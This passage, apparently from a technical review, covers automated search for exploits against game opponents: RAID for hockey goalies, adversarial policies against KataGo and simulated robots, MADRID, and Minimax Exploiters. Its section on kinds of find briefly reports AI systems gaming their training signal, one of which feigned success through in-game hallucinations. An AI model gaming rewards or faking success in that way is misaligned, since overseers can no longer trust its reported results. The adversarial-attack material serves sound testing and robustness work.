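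The studio wants to know how to beat the goalie it plans to release, and evolving the goalie as well would not show that. The method would also need a lot of computation. The three test games were simple and ran in parallel on a graphics card, and their networks were tiny, with about 770 weights each in *Pong*, compared with over a million in the hockey networks.

### Training in sequence or all at once

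*Diversity for Contingency* (2023) describes two methods that trained agents one after another before RAID did. Zhang, Yu and Turk trained an extra network on each finished agent's behaviour and used it to reward new agents for unfamiliar behaviour. Zhou and colleagues limited each new agent to behaviour that the earlier ones were unlikely to produce. Such methods need extra networks or a careful balance between several rewards. RAID instead uses a short list and a distance check.

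Training agents one at a time can miss good combinations of exploits. Suppose backhands work from three spots in a row, 1.5 metres apart, with goal rates of 80%, 85% and 80%. RAID finds the middle spot first, and the 2-metre circle around it then covers the other two. A method that chose two agents together could pick the outer spots, which are 3 metres apart.

Fu and colleagues proved that halving the minimum distance between strategies makes up for this. A sequential search then finds a set whose total reward is at least as high as that of the best set chosen together under the full distance. In the example, halving the radius to 1 metre lets RAID add one of the outer spots after the middle one. Their goal rates total 165%, compared with 160% for the two outer spots. The proof assumes that every search finds the best policy available to it, which real training doesn't guarantee.

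Their experiments also favoured the sequential approach. In a simple navigation task with five landmarks, five agents trained in sequence reached 4.5 different landmarks on average, while five trained together reached only 2.2. Agents that learn together have to behave differently from each other while all of them are still changing, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 435 with 30. In two of the football scenarios, joint training needed more memory than the researchers' graphics card had.

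However, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that sequential training can take longer. A studio with ten computers can't train ten RAID agents at once, because each agent needs the previous agent's list. Fuchs and colleagues accept this delay in return for a method that testers can run without knowing much about reinforcement learning. The delay seems tolerable, since finding ten strategies takes 14 hours, roughly an overnight run, and later strategies become rare anyway.

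Under the similarity rule, a backhand on the list never affects the reward for a snapshot, so a studio could save time by giving each shot type its own computer and its own list. Each search would reward only goals of its type, and the searches could run in parallel without exchanging data. Some computers would waste time on shot types that never work, but the method would stay just as simple.

### Is a rule made for hockey easier to use?

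Fuchs and colleagues also argue that testers can adjust a distance in metres more easily than the settings of a general method like DOMiNO, but Zahavy and colleagues call their own settings interpretable. They are partly right, since a tester could easily understand "at least half as good as the best agent" if the reward is close to the goal rate. But DOMiNO's optional target for the distance between agents is much harder to judge, because a distance of 1 between lists of average positions and velocities means much less to a hockey-game tester than 2 metres on the ice.

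A clear rule is also easier to repair. Both failures of RAID's description came from its hockey-specific shortcuts, but the rule was so simple that the researchers could see what had gone wrong and correct it. Still, a method that compares whole attempts would at least have had something to record for a goal without a shot.

The advantage is smaller in situations that are hard to describe. If five attackers play against a full defence, it may be hard to tell from the final shot how they got past the defenders. Fu and colleagues' method, SIPO, instead compares the positions of the players and the ball throughout an attempt, without rules written for football. Among the methods tested with ten agents in a scenario of three attackers against one defender, SIPO's two versions found 4.3 and 5.7 strategies on average, and the others found between 2.3 and 3.7. Some of SIPO's agents learned the one-two,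 in which a player passes to a teammate and gets the ball back behind the defender. No other method in the comparison found it. Like RAID, SIPO trains its agents one after another, so a studio could keep RAID's order of training and replace only the similarity rule.

Fuchs and colleagues compared RAID only with repeated plain training. They showed convincingly that withholding rewards helps, since ten iterations found ten strategies and 20 plain runs found two. They didn't show that RAID would find more strategies in the same hockey game than DOMiNO, DUPLEX, MAP-Elites or SIPO. Counting strategies by the 2-metre rule would favour RAID, because RAID trains its agents to satisfy that rule. A fairer comparison would give every method the same computing time and have the NHL developers count the separate goalie mistakes each one uncovered.

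## Attacking opponents that were themselves trained

A neural network's mistakes are harder to trace than those of an opponent with hand-written rules. When a defender in *FIFA 99* slowed down near the goal line, a developer could look for the rule behind the mistake. A network's behavior comes from thousands or millions of weights that training adjusted together, so the developer has no such rule to read.

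Training also leaves gaps in an opponent's play. Many game-playing networks learn through *self-play*, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. If none of those copies tries a certain trick, the agent gets no practice against it, however many games it plays. An attacking agent trained from scratch may try tricks that the copies never did.

### Winning without standing up

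Gleave and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots. They used the term *adversarial policy* for an attacker that learns to use ordinary play to make one particular trained agent fail. Their games included a football penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and *You Shall Not Pass*, in which a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line.

The tested agents had trained through self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze them and trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers received a reward only at the end of each game. They could play the tested agent any number of times but had no access to its weights.

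In *You Shall Not Pass*, a normal blocker beats the runner 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker wins 86% of the time and never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. In the penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper doesn't stand up either.

An unfamiliar opponent isn't enough to beat the agents in sumo or *You Shall Not Pass*. The researchers tried opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all, and these won less than 1% of games. The attacker has to find the particular positions that make the agents fail. The evidence from the shootout is weaker, because the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50% of the time.

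The researchers also tested a runner that couldn't see where the blocker was. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the adversarial one. This attack therefore works through what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way.

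The attack was less effective in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. One attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and its opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other wrestlers, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. Attackers with four-legged bodies also did poorly. Gleave and colleagues think this is because those bodies have fewer joint positions for the attacker to manipulate, 15 compared with 24 for the two-legged wrestlers. But the two body types also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

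A player in a commercial game usually chooses from a set of animated moves and can't pose a character's body freely, so attacks based on strange body positions are probably harder to find there than in a robot simulator. A trained opponent could still have a tactical weakness.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the Go program KataGo, a much harder target than simulated robots that have only just learned to walk and kick. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned through self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses the network to search through possible continuations before each move. The researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines. They estimate that KataGo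 with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker uses the same kind of network and search, but its training differs in three ways:

1. It plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
2. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it asks KataGo's network for the next move, because KataGo wouldn't necessarily choose the same move as the attacker.
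3. It starts against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The attacker has to run KataGo's network on positions of its choice, which requires more access than the robot attack did. A studio testing its own opponent would have that access.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and looked for another exploit, much as RAID excludes a known shot before training the next agent.

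The next attacker found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
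|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games in each of the last two rows, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. More search seems to help KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues treat the attacker's losses to amateurs as part of the evidence for an exploit. If the attacker could also beat everyone else, it might have won by being a better Go player. A studio could run a similar check in a fighting game by having the attacking agent play several other opponents. If it beats only the one it trained against, it has probably found a weakness specific to that opponent.

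The weakness can also be specific to one version of a network. An attacker trained against the latest KataGo did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Attackers that had learned to beat the much earlier version did poorly against both later ones. A studio that retrains its opponent may therefore need to search for exploits again.

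### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

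The attacking program had much less success against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though both can lose to the same strategy. The attacker still predicted KataGo's moves, but its new opponents played different ones. People could keep the general plan and adapt the details, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that ring attacks also work on the Go programs Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The attacker's win rate therefore greatly underestimated how widely the weakness was shared. Testers could likewise miss a weakness that remains in a new version of a game opponent if the old attacking agent fails and nobody tries its strategy by hand.

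Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years after its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. This is good evidence that automated search can find a simple strategy that skilled people have missed, even one that people can learn to use.

### Later versions of KataGo

The 97.3% win rate applies to a KataGo network from 2022. KataGo's developer later added ring positions to the training, but the program could still lose to new versions of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained an attacker that won 56% of games against a network from May 2024 using 65,536 visits. These figures don't measure how vulnerable KataGo is today.

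Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't need a ring and instead gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. This attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 network with 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. To encourage a new strategy, the researchers started its training from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use the ring.

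Most of the other successful attackers again used the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, classed two attacks that looked different as further examples of the same weakness. So repeated training runs can find one weakness in several forms, much as the 20 plain hockey runs kept finding the same two shots.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to see if KataGo's network design caused the problem. One of those two attacks also beat the new program, so they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An agent that only plays equally strong copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in those games but fails badly when the stones form a ring.

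More recent work applies a similar idea to networks that learn a board game by predicting the next move from the moves so far. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attackers that try to make such a network reply with an illegal move. One attacker checks, for each legal move it could play, how much probability the network would give to its most likely illegal reply, and plays the move for which that probability is highest. Another plays the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability. Comparing the two would distinguish the effect of a targeted attack from the effect of unfamiliar moves, as the random opponents did in the robot games. A program can recognise an illegal move, so this kind of failure is easier to test for than an exploit.

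### Searching for positions where a trained team fails

Researchers can also look for a trained opponent's weaknesses without training an attacker. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) developed MADRID, a method that searches for starting positions from which a trained team plays badly. They tested it on TiZero, a set of agents that had trained for 45 days to play eleven-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and the simulator controls the goalkeeper.

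MADRID places the ball and the 20 outfield players on the pitch and lets them play for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. It then checks whether another team, called the *reference policy*, would have done better from the same position. Both the reference policy and TiZero play that position against TiZero. The difference between their results is an estimate of *regret*:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}).$$

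Here $V$ is the average outcome over four repetitions, counting 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. The subtraction matters because some positions are easy for anyone.

| Reference policy against TiZero | TiZero against itself | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores (1) | First team scores (1) | 0 |
| Reference scores (1) | Nobody scores (0) | 1 |
| Nobody scores (0) | First team concedes (−1) | 1 |
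| Reference scores (1) | First team concedes (−1) | 2 |

The reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the simulator's three built-in bots. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by the area where the ball starts. For each combination of area and reference policy, 8,160 in all, it uses MAP-Elites to keep the position with the highest TiZero regret it has found. It makes new positions by moving the players and the ball slightly at random.

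On random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. On about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and found several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero's players sometimes shot into their own goal without any pressure.
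- They passed to teammates who were clearly offside.
- They always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a player moving slowly with the ball could get past three defenders.
- They shot from narrow angles when they could have moved to a better spot.
- They kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance to score.

Four repetitions leave plenty of room for luck. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy are equally good from a certain position, and each scores half the time while its opponent never does. The chance that the reference policy scores four times out of four and TiZero never scores is

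$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}.$$

If all 8,160 slots held such positions, about 32 would appear to have a regret of 1 after a single test. As with the Calgary group's button sequences, testers would need to replay the positions many more times.

A player also can't arrange 20 footballers before an attack. An own goal from an arrangement that never occurs in a match isn't an exploit, although it might lead developers to a wider problem. Dribbling slowly past the defence is more useful to players because they can try it in almost any match. The method seems best suited to set pieces such as corner kicks, where footballers regularly start from similar positions. The Alberta group did an earlier search of this kind when it mapped *FIFA 99* corners.

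*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, describes MADRID as fast and training-free. The search is both, but 48 of the 51 reference policies it uses came from TiZero's 45 days of training. A studio that trains its own opponent could get such reference policies with little extra effort by saving earlier versions of the opponent during training.

### Using attackers to train a stronger opponent

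Some developers include attacking agents in an opponent's training, to find and correct weaknesses before the opponent is finished. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its program for playing *StarCraft II*. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaStar's training as a league. The *main agent* has to do well against a large pool of opponents, mostly its own earlier versions, and meets the hardest ones most often. A *main exploiter* trains only against the latest main agent and looks for a strategy that beats it. The exploiter then joins the pool, so the main agent has to learn a defence. *League exploiters* look for strategies that work against the whole pool.

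AlphaStar's training took 44 days, which is impractical for a studio whose game changes every day because the results would be out of date before training finished. Bairamian and colleagues, from Ubisoft and McGill University, tried to train exploiters faster by using something that only a trained opponent has.

Many trained agents contain a Q-function, an estimate of future reward like the one SAC uses. In a zero-sum game, a bad position for the opponent should be a good one for the exploiter. The Minimax Exploiter therefore gets a reward based on the opponent's own estimate:

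$$r_{\text{minimax}} = r - \beta \gamma \max_b Q_\omega(s', b).$$

The ordinary reward is $r$, and $Q_\omega(s', b)$ is the opponent's estimate of the value of taking action $b$ in the next state, $s'$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much that estimate counts, and the extra term is zero at the end of the game.

For example, suppose a win is worth 10, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is close to 1. If the opponent's estimate of its return is 5 after one attack and −5 after another, the exploiter gets about 0.1 more reward for the second. It receives this reward immediately, so it can learn which attack was better before the fight ends.

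### When the opponent's estimate is wrong

A reward based on the opponent's estimate of its position works best when that estimate is accurate, but an exploit may depend on a misjudgment. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. An exploiter whose reward relied heavily on this estimate would have received a penalty during almost the entire attack. The scoring-chance reward in the NHL study has a similar problem, because it gives larger rewards for shots that the game already rates highly.

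Bairamian and colleagues recognise that the estimate will be inaccurate and recommend giving it a small weight. They tested this in Connect 4 against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. An agent that relied entirely on this opponent's evaluation failed to learn, while one that gave it a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than an agent with the ordinary reward.

They also shift the extra term so that it is never positive, since an exploiter could otherwise collect reward by repeating a favourable position instead of winning, but they don't guarantee that the best strategy stays the same. The term doesn't have the safe form that Ng and colleagues derived, because it counts the opponent's estimate for the new state without cancelling the estimate for the previous one.

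### For Honor

Bairamian and colleagues tested the method on duels between two knights in *For Honor*, a Ubisoft fighting game. Every 100 milliseconds, the agents could choose one of 36 ready-made actions, such as attacks, blocks and dodges.

The main agent started from a network that already won at least 85% of its duels against the game's scripted fighter. A new exploiter then trained from scratch against a frozen copy of the main agent until the exploiter also won 85% of its duels. The main agent then had to beat every opponent in the pool at the same rate before the next exploiter could start. The league used one machine to run the game and two graphics processors for training.

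The researchers compared the Minimax Exploiter with three others. The ordinary one earned a reward only for winning or losing a duel, an aggressive one also earned a reward for each hit, and a defensive one got a penalty for each hit it took. In each of three 24-hour runs, the Minimax Exploiter produced 11 successful exploiters. The aggressive and defensive versions reached nine in their best runs, and the ordinary version produced fewer. In a session of over 100 hours, the Minimax version produced 16 and the ordinary version 13. New exploits probably became harder to find as the main agent improved, as they did in the longer RAID run.

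The researchers then took the main agent from each version's best run and had these agents fight 1,000 duels against one another. The one trained with the Minimax Exploiter beat all the others.

| Opponent trained with | Win rate of the Minimax-trained agent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary exploiter | 80% |
| Defensive exploiter | 70% |
| Aggressive exploiter | 66% |

This shows that the Minimax version produced a stronger fighter in the same training time, at least in its best run, but not how many weaknesses the fighter still had. KataGo, for example, could beat any human professional and still lost to a strategy that none of its usual opponents used. A better test would freeze each of the four main agents and train new attackers against it, with the same computing time for each.

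The aggressive version shows that simple rewards can work well. In the Atari game *Boxing*, rewarding each landed punch worked better than the Minimax reward. The opponent's estimate is most likely to be useful when nobody knows which smaller achievements to reward.

### Trained opponents in commercial games

Trained opponents now appear in commercial games as well as in research. Sestini and colleagues list several games that use trained agents, including *Gran Turismo*, *Naruto Mobile* and *Arena Breakout*, though they say the technique still isn't common in the industry. They also trained a goalkeeper for *FC 25*, and EA adopted their method for the most recent release of the series.

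The goalkeeper's network controls where he moves and how fast. It replaces a hand-written positioning system that was complicated to maintain. In a test with 2,000 shots of different types, the trained goalkeeper succeeded 73% of the time and the old one 66%. An experienced player played 400 short games against the two goalkeepers without knowing which one he was facing. He scored in 25% of the games against the trained goalkeeper and 29% of those against the old one.

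These results describe average performance, and a goalkeeper with a better average could still have a spot from which players score almost every time. To find such problems, professional players and EA's testers play against the goalkeeper and report situations it handles badly, including exploits. The team also keeps 344 automated tests of critical situations and adds one when a tester finds a new problem. The trained goalkeeper passed 91.5% of these tests and the old system passed 94%, which isn't surprising because the studio originally wrote the tests for the old system.

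None of this trains an attacking agent to beat the goalkeeper. The fixed shots and tests cover situations that someone chose in advance, and human testers can try only so many ideas. KataGo is the only trained opponent attacked in the studies above that ordinary players already faced. Its results are therefore the closest evidence for what an exploit search might find in a released game, but Go is a turn-based board game and KataGo was built to win, while a football goalkeeper has to react in real time and also look human.

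The *FC 25* goalkeeper would be a practical target for such a search. The attacker could use the low-graphics version of the game that the researchers used for training, with the goalkeeper's network frozen. The network controls only the goalkeeper's positioning, so a goal might come from a weakness in another part of the game. To check, testers could try the winning strategy against the old positioning system. If it scores just as often, the network probably isn't the cause.

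## Judging, repairing and retesting

A finished RAID run gives testers a set of agents and, for each one, a shot type, a spot on the ice and a goal rate. Testers can't tell from this information alone whether the game needs fixing. Someone has to watch the agents play, decide what each one has found, report the real problems to a developer and check afterwards that the repair worked. Fuchs and colleagues don't automate the judging or the checking.

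### Four kinds of find

An agent that scores too often may have found a weakness in the opponent or something else. The hockey examples in the table are invented.

| What the agent found | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness of the opponent | The goalie drops too early after one particular deke | Change the goalie |
| A fault in the game's rules or physics | The puck passes through the goalie's pads | Change the physics, since a smarter goalie wouldn't help |
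| A fault in the test setup | The program counts a goal after the attempt has ended | Correct the setup and rerun the search |
| A strategy the designers want | A difficult deke that should beat the goalie | Leave the game alone |

Testers can often separate the first two by playing the same strategy against several versions of the goalie. If the puck goes in equally often against all of them, the physics is worth checking.

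Setup faults are easy to mistake for discoveries. RAID's program at first recorded nothing for goals scored without a shot, so later agents kept earning rewards for a trick an earlier agent had already found. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. The paper separates systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. In exploit testing, the first kind of behaviour usually indicates a fault in the setup and the second a fault in the game. An ordinary exploit fits neither group well, because the agent earns its reward legitimately and stays within the rules.

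### The Q\*bert scoring bug

In the 1980s arcade game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and has to change the colour of every cube by landing on it, while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play the Atari version. They used an evolution strategy, which makes hundreds of slightly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each copy and blends the best ones into the next network. They wanted to compare learning algorithms and weren't looking for bugs.

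One network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game didn't move on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out.

In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, said the exploit didn't look right, but he doubted the arcade version would do the same. The fault may therefore lie in the Atari conversion. Making the enemies smarter probably wouldn't fix it, because the exploit doesn't seem to involve them.

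The network couldn't trigger the bug reliably. In 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, it got a low score 22 times, so a tester who watched a single game would most likely have seen nothing unusual. The average score is also misleading, because no game ends near it. The best of the study's three final networks averaged about 263,000 points, roughly what 8 games near a million and 22 ordinary games would produce.

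The evolution strategy found a second trick that is harder to classify. The agent waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the cycle.

This trick combines a weakness of the opponent with a fault in the rules. The enemy shouldn't follow the player over the edge, and killing it shouldn't earn enough points to replace the life the player loses. A developer could break the cycle by changing either. If the designers like the idea of luring an enemy to its death and object only to the endless repetition, changing the points would be the better repair.

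### Who decides

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a behaviour counts as a fault. A simple program can serve as the oracle for crashes. An oracle for exploits has to compare what happened with what the designers intended, which studios seldom write down in a form that a program can read.

Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave the decision to an expert. They list this as a limitation, since RAID can't distinguish an exploit from a good shot that the designers planned. They don't reveal which six strategies matched the playtesters' earlier finds, because players could use the information. The precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the judgement or learn how the team classed the remaining strategies.

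A program could do part of the work if designers wrote down some of their expectations. In an example from Southey and colleagues, a designer believes that no shooter can score from more than 6 metres away. A tester can compare that belief with the rules the researchers' tool learned from *FIFA 99*. The designer of an NHL game could set a maximum goal rate for each shot type and distance, and a program could flag every strategy that exceeds it.

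Such a table would help testers decide what to watch first. It couldn't replace watching, because designers would have to list every kind of goal in advance, and nobody would have thought to include goals scored without a shot. Southey and colleagues also observe that designers are mostly balancing loosely defined objectives.

### Putting known shots on the list

Testers can use the expert's decisions to guide the next search. If they enter the wanted shots and the unrepaired exploits in RAID's list beforehand, they don't have to review the same goals after every search. Each entry needs only a shot type and a position.

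The drawback is that RAID stops checking anything on the list. Suppose the designers want a wrist shot from a certain spot to score 30% of the time, and the testers enter it as a wanted strategy. If a later change to the goalie raises the shot's scoring rate to 90%, the next search won't report the shot. The entry also hides any other exploit that ends in a wrist shot within 2 metres of the same spot. A studio that uses the list this way should measure the wanted shots separately after each change, or occasionally run a search with an empty list.

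Once a developer claims to have fixed an exploit, testers have to remove it from the list of known exploits before the next search. Otherwise the agents have no incentive to try it, and its absence from the results doesn't show that the fix worked.

### What a find reveals

For each strategy, a developer gets a reproducible situation and a measured success rate. The recording shows where the forward started, how he approached the net and what the goalie did. This information is much more useful than a player's complaint that the goalie is too easy.

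Finding the cause usually takes more work. The *FIFA 99* corner-kick map showed where the ball should land, but the researchers had to watch replays to see that a defender was running away from it. Replays may not help much with a trained opponent. The attack in which the Go program KataGo gives away two stones puzzled Tseng and colleagues, because KataGo had trained with the rule against repeating a board position and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

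KataGo's developer later found that the network's predictions in such positions didn't change when he changed the rule. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network hasn't learned to recognise the positions where it does. The attack exposed the mistake, but he had to examine the network's output to reach even a tentative explanation.

The studio also can't tell from a success rate how many players will find the trick. The BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks the program used in *Q\*bert*, though the game was decades old. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found them with training runs that each used 400 processors for ten hours. But in a popular online game, one player with a video channel may be enough to spread a trick to everyone else.

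Nor can testers easily estimate how many exploits remain. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

In their first ten iterations, the two RAID runs each found ten strategies, most of them shared. If nine matched, the capture-recapture estimate would be $10 \times 10 / 9$, or about 11 strategies in total. But the longer run later found nine more, for a total of 19. The formula assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find. Two RAID runs tend to find the same easy strategies first, so a large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is.

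### Retesting with a new search

Fuchs and colleagues warn against relying on another RAID run to check whether a change to the goalie has removed an exploit. Each of their two runs missed at least one strategy that the other found, so an exploit can disappear from the results even though nobody has repaired it.

Suppose a single search finds a certain exploit with probability $q$ while it is still in the game. The probability that $n$ independent searches all miss it is

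$$(1 - q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 50%, the chance that five searches all miss an unrepaired exploit is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. RAID's ten-iteration run took 14 hours, so five such runs would take about 70 hours on one computer. An exploit that is harder to find would take much longer to rule out with the same confidence.

| Chance that one search finds the exploit | Chance that five searches all miss it | Searches needed to get below 5% | Time at 14 hours each |
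|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 2 | 28 hours |
| 50% | 3% | 5 | 70 hours |
| 20% | 33% | 14 | 196 hours |

Testers don't know which row applies to them, because one hit in two searches is compatible with almost any value of $q$. Estimating $q$ well would take many more searches on the old version of the game.

The chance that the exploit is still there also depends on how often repairs work, so it isn't the same as the 3%. If only one attempted repair in five succeeds, that chance is still about 11% after five clean searches.

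A studio could shorten the new search by putting every known strategy on RAID's list except the one it has just repaired. The first agent would then have fewer alternatives and might return to the old exploit sooner if it still worked. One iteration took about 1.4 hours in the shorter run, so ten separate attempts would fit into the 14 hours of a full search. The NHL study doesn't test this method, and the time saved depends on how often a single agent finds the exploit. The method would also fail if another listed strategy had the same shot type as the repaired one and lay within 2 metres of it.

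### Retesting with the old agent

The studio can quickly test the repaired goalie by having it play against the agent that found the exploit. If the agent still scores on most of its attempts, the repair has failed and the developer can keep working on it.

If the trained agent stops scoring after a change to the goalie, the testers have learned very little. Fuchs and colleagues point out that an agent fits the exact behaviour of the opponent it trained against, so a slight change in that behaviour can make it fail. If the goalie starts moving a tenth of a second later, for example, the agent may reach the net in a situation it never saw in training and lose the puck, even though a player who noticed the new timing could still score the same way.

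Testers could train the old agent for a while against the new goalie. This might be faster than starting over, but it isn't reliable. In the *Street Fighter II* experiments, further training worked well against one new character and badly against another.

### Retesting by hand

Fuchs and colleagues conclude that playtesters still have to imitate the strategy themselves. This sounds old-fashioned for an automated method, but the arithmetic favours it. If a strategy has a true success rate of $p$, a tester fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

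$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failed attempts in a row | Success rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Even at a minute per attempt, 30 attempts take half an hour, compared with 70 hours for the five searches.

The result is informative only if the tester could perform the strategy before the repair. A tester who scored on 5% of attempts against the old goalie has a 21% chance of missing 30 times in a row against the new one, even if the repair changed nothing. Testers should therefore measure their own goal rate against the old version first and make the new attempts from the same starting positions.

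Zero goals may also be the wrong target. If the designers want the shot to work 30% of the time, a goalie who always stops it is too good. If the shot scores at most four times in 30 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 30%. If it scores five times, the tester needs more attempts to be that confident.

Thirty failed attempts show only that one strategy, as one person performed it, no longer works well. A backhand from a metre further left might still fool the goalie in the same way, and a new search might find it. It makes sense to test a repair with the old agent first, because that takes almost no effort, then have a person try the strategy, and run a new search only on repairs that pass both tests.

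### Repairing KataGo

The repairs to the Go program KataGo are the best documented, partly because researchers kept attacking it after each one. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The program may not pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory.

No such rule is available for the ring attack. KataGo's developer turned to *adversarial training*, which adds examples of an attack to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games against itself started from hand-written ring positions. Go players online then found other kinds of ring. The developer added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

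By May 2023, KataGo's repaired network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when researchers continued training the attacker against this network, the attacker won 47% of games, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. Retesting with only the original attacker would have missed this remaining weakness.

New attackers still beat later versions, which had more adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues report most of the results in the table. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

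| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | About 6% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Trained for this version | 65,536 | 56% |

KataGo's May and December 2023 networks faced different attackers, so the increase from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The repairs probably helped, because no later attacker in the table matched the original 97%. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the latest attacks, but an attacker still beat the May 2024 network with a larger, elongated ring.

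For a commercial game, a partial repair like this could be good enough if it makes the trick too difficult for players. Tseng and colleagues found that a human expert could still reproduce several of the attacks on the defended programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows a game from March 2024 in which Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, beat KataGo's December 2023 network when it was using only one visit per move. According to the website, the attack requires more precision as the search grows and is hard for people to learn.

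### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough repair. They started with the undefended 2022 network and its original attacker, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

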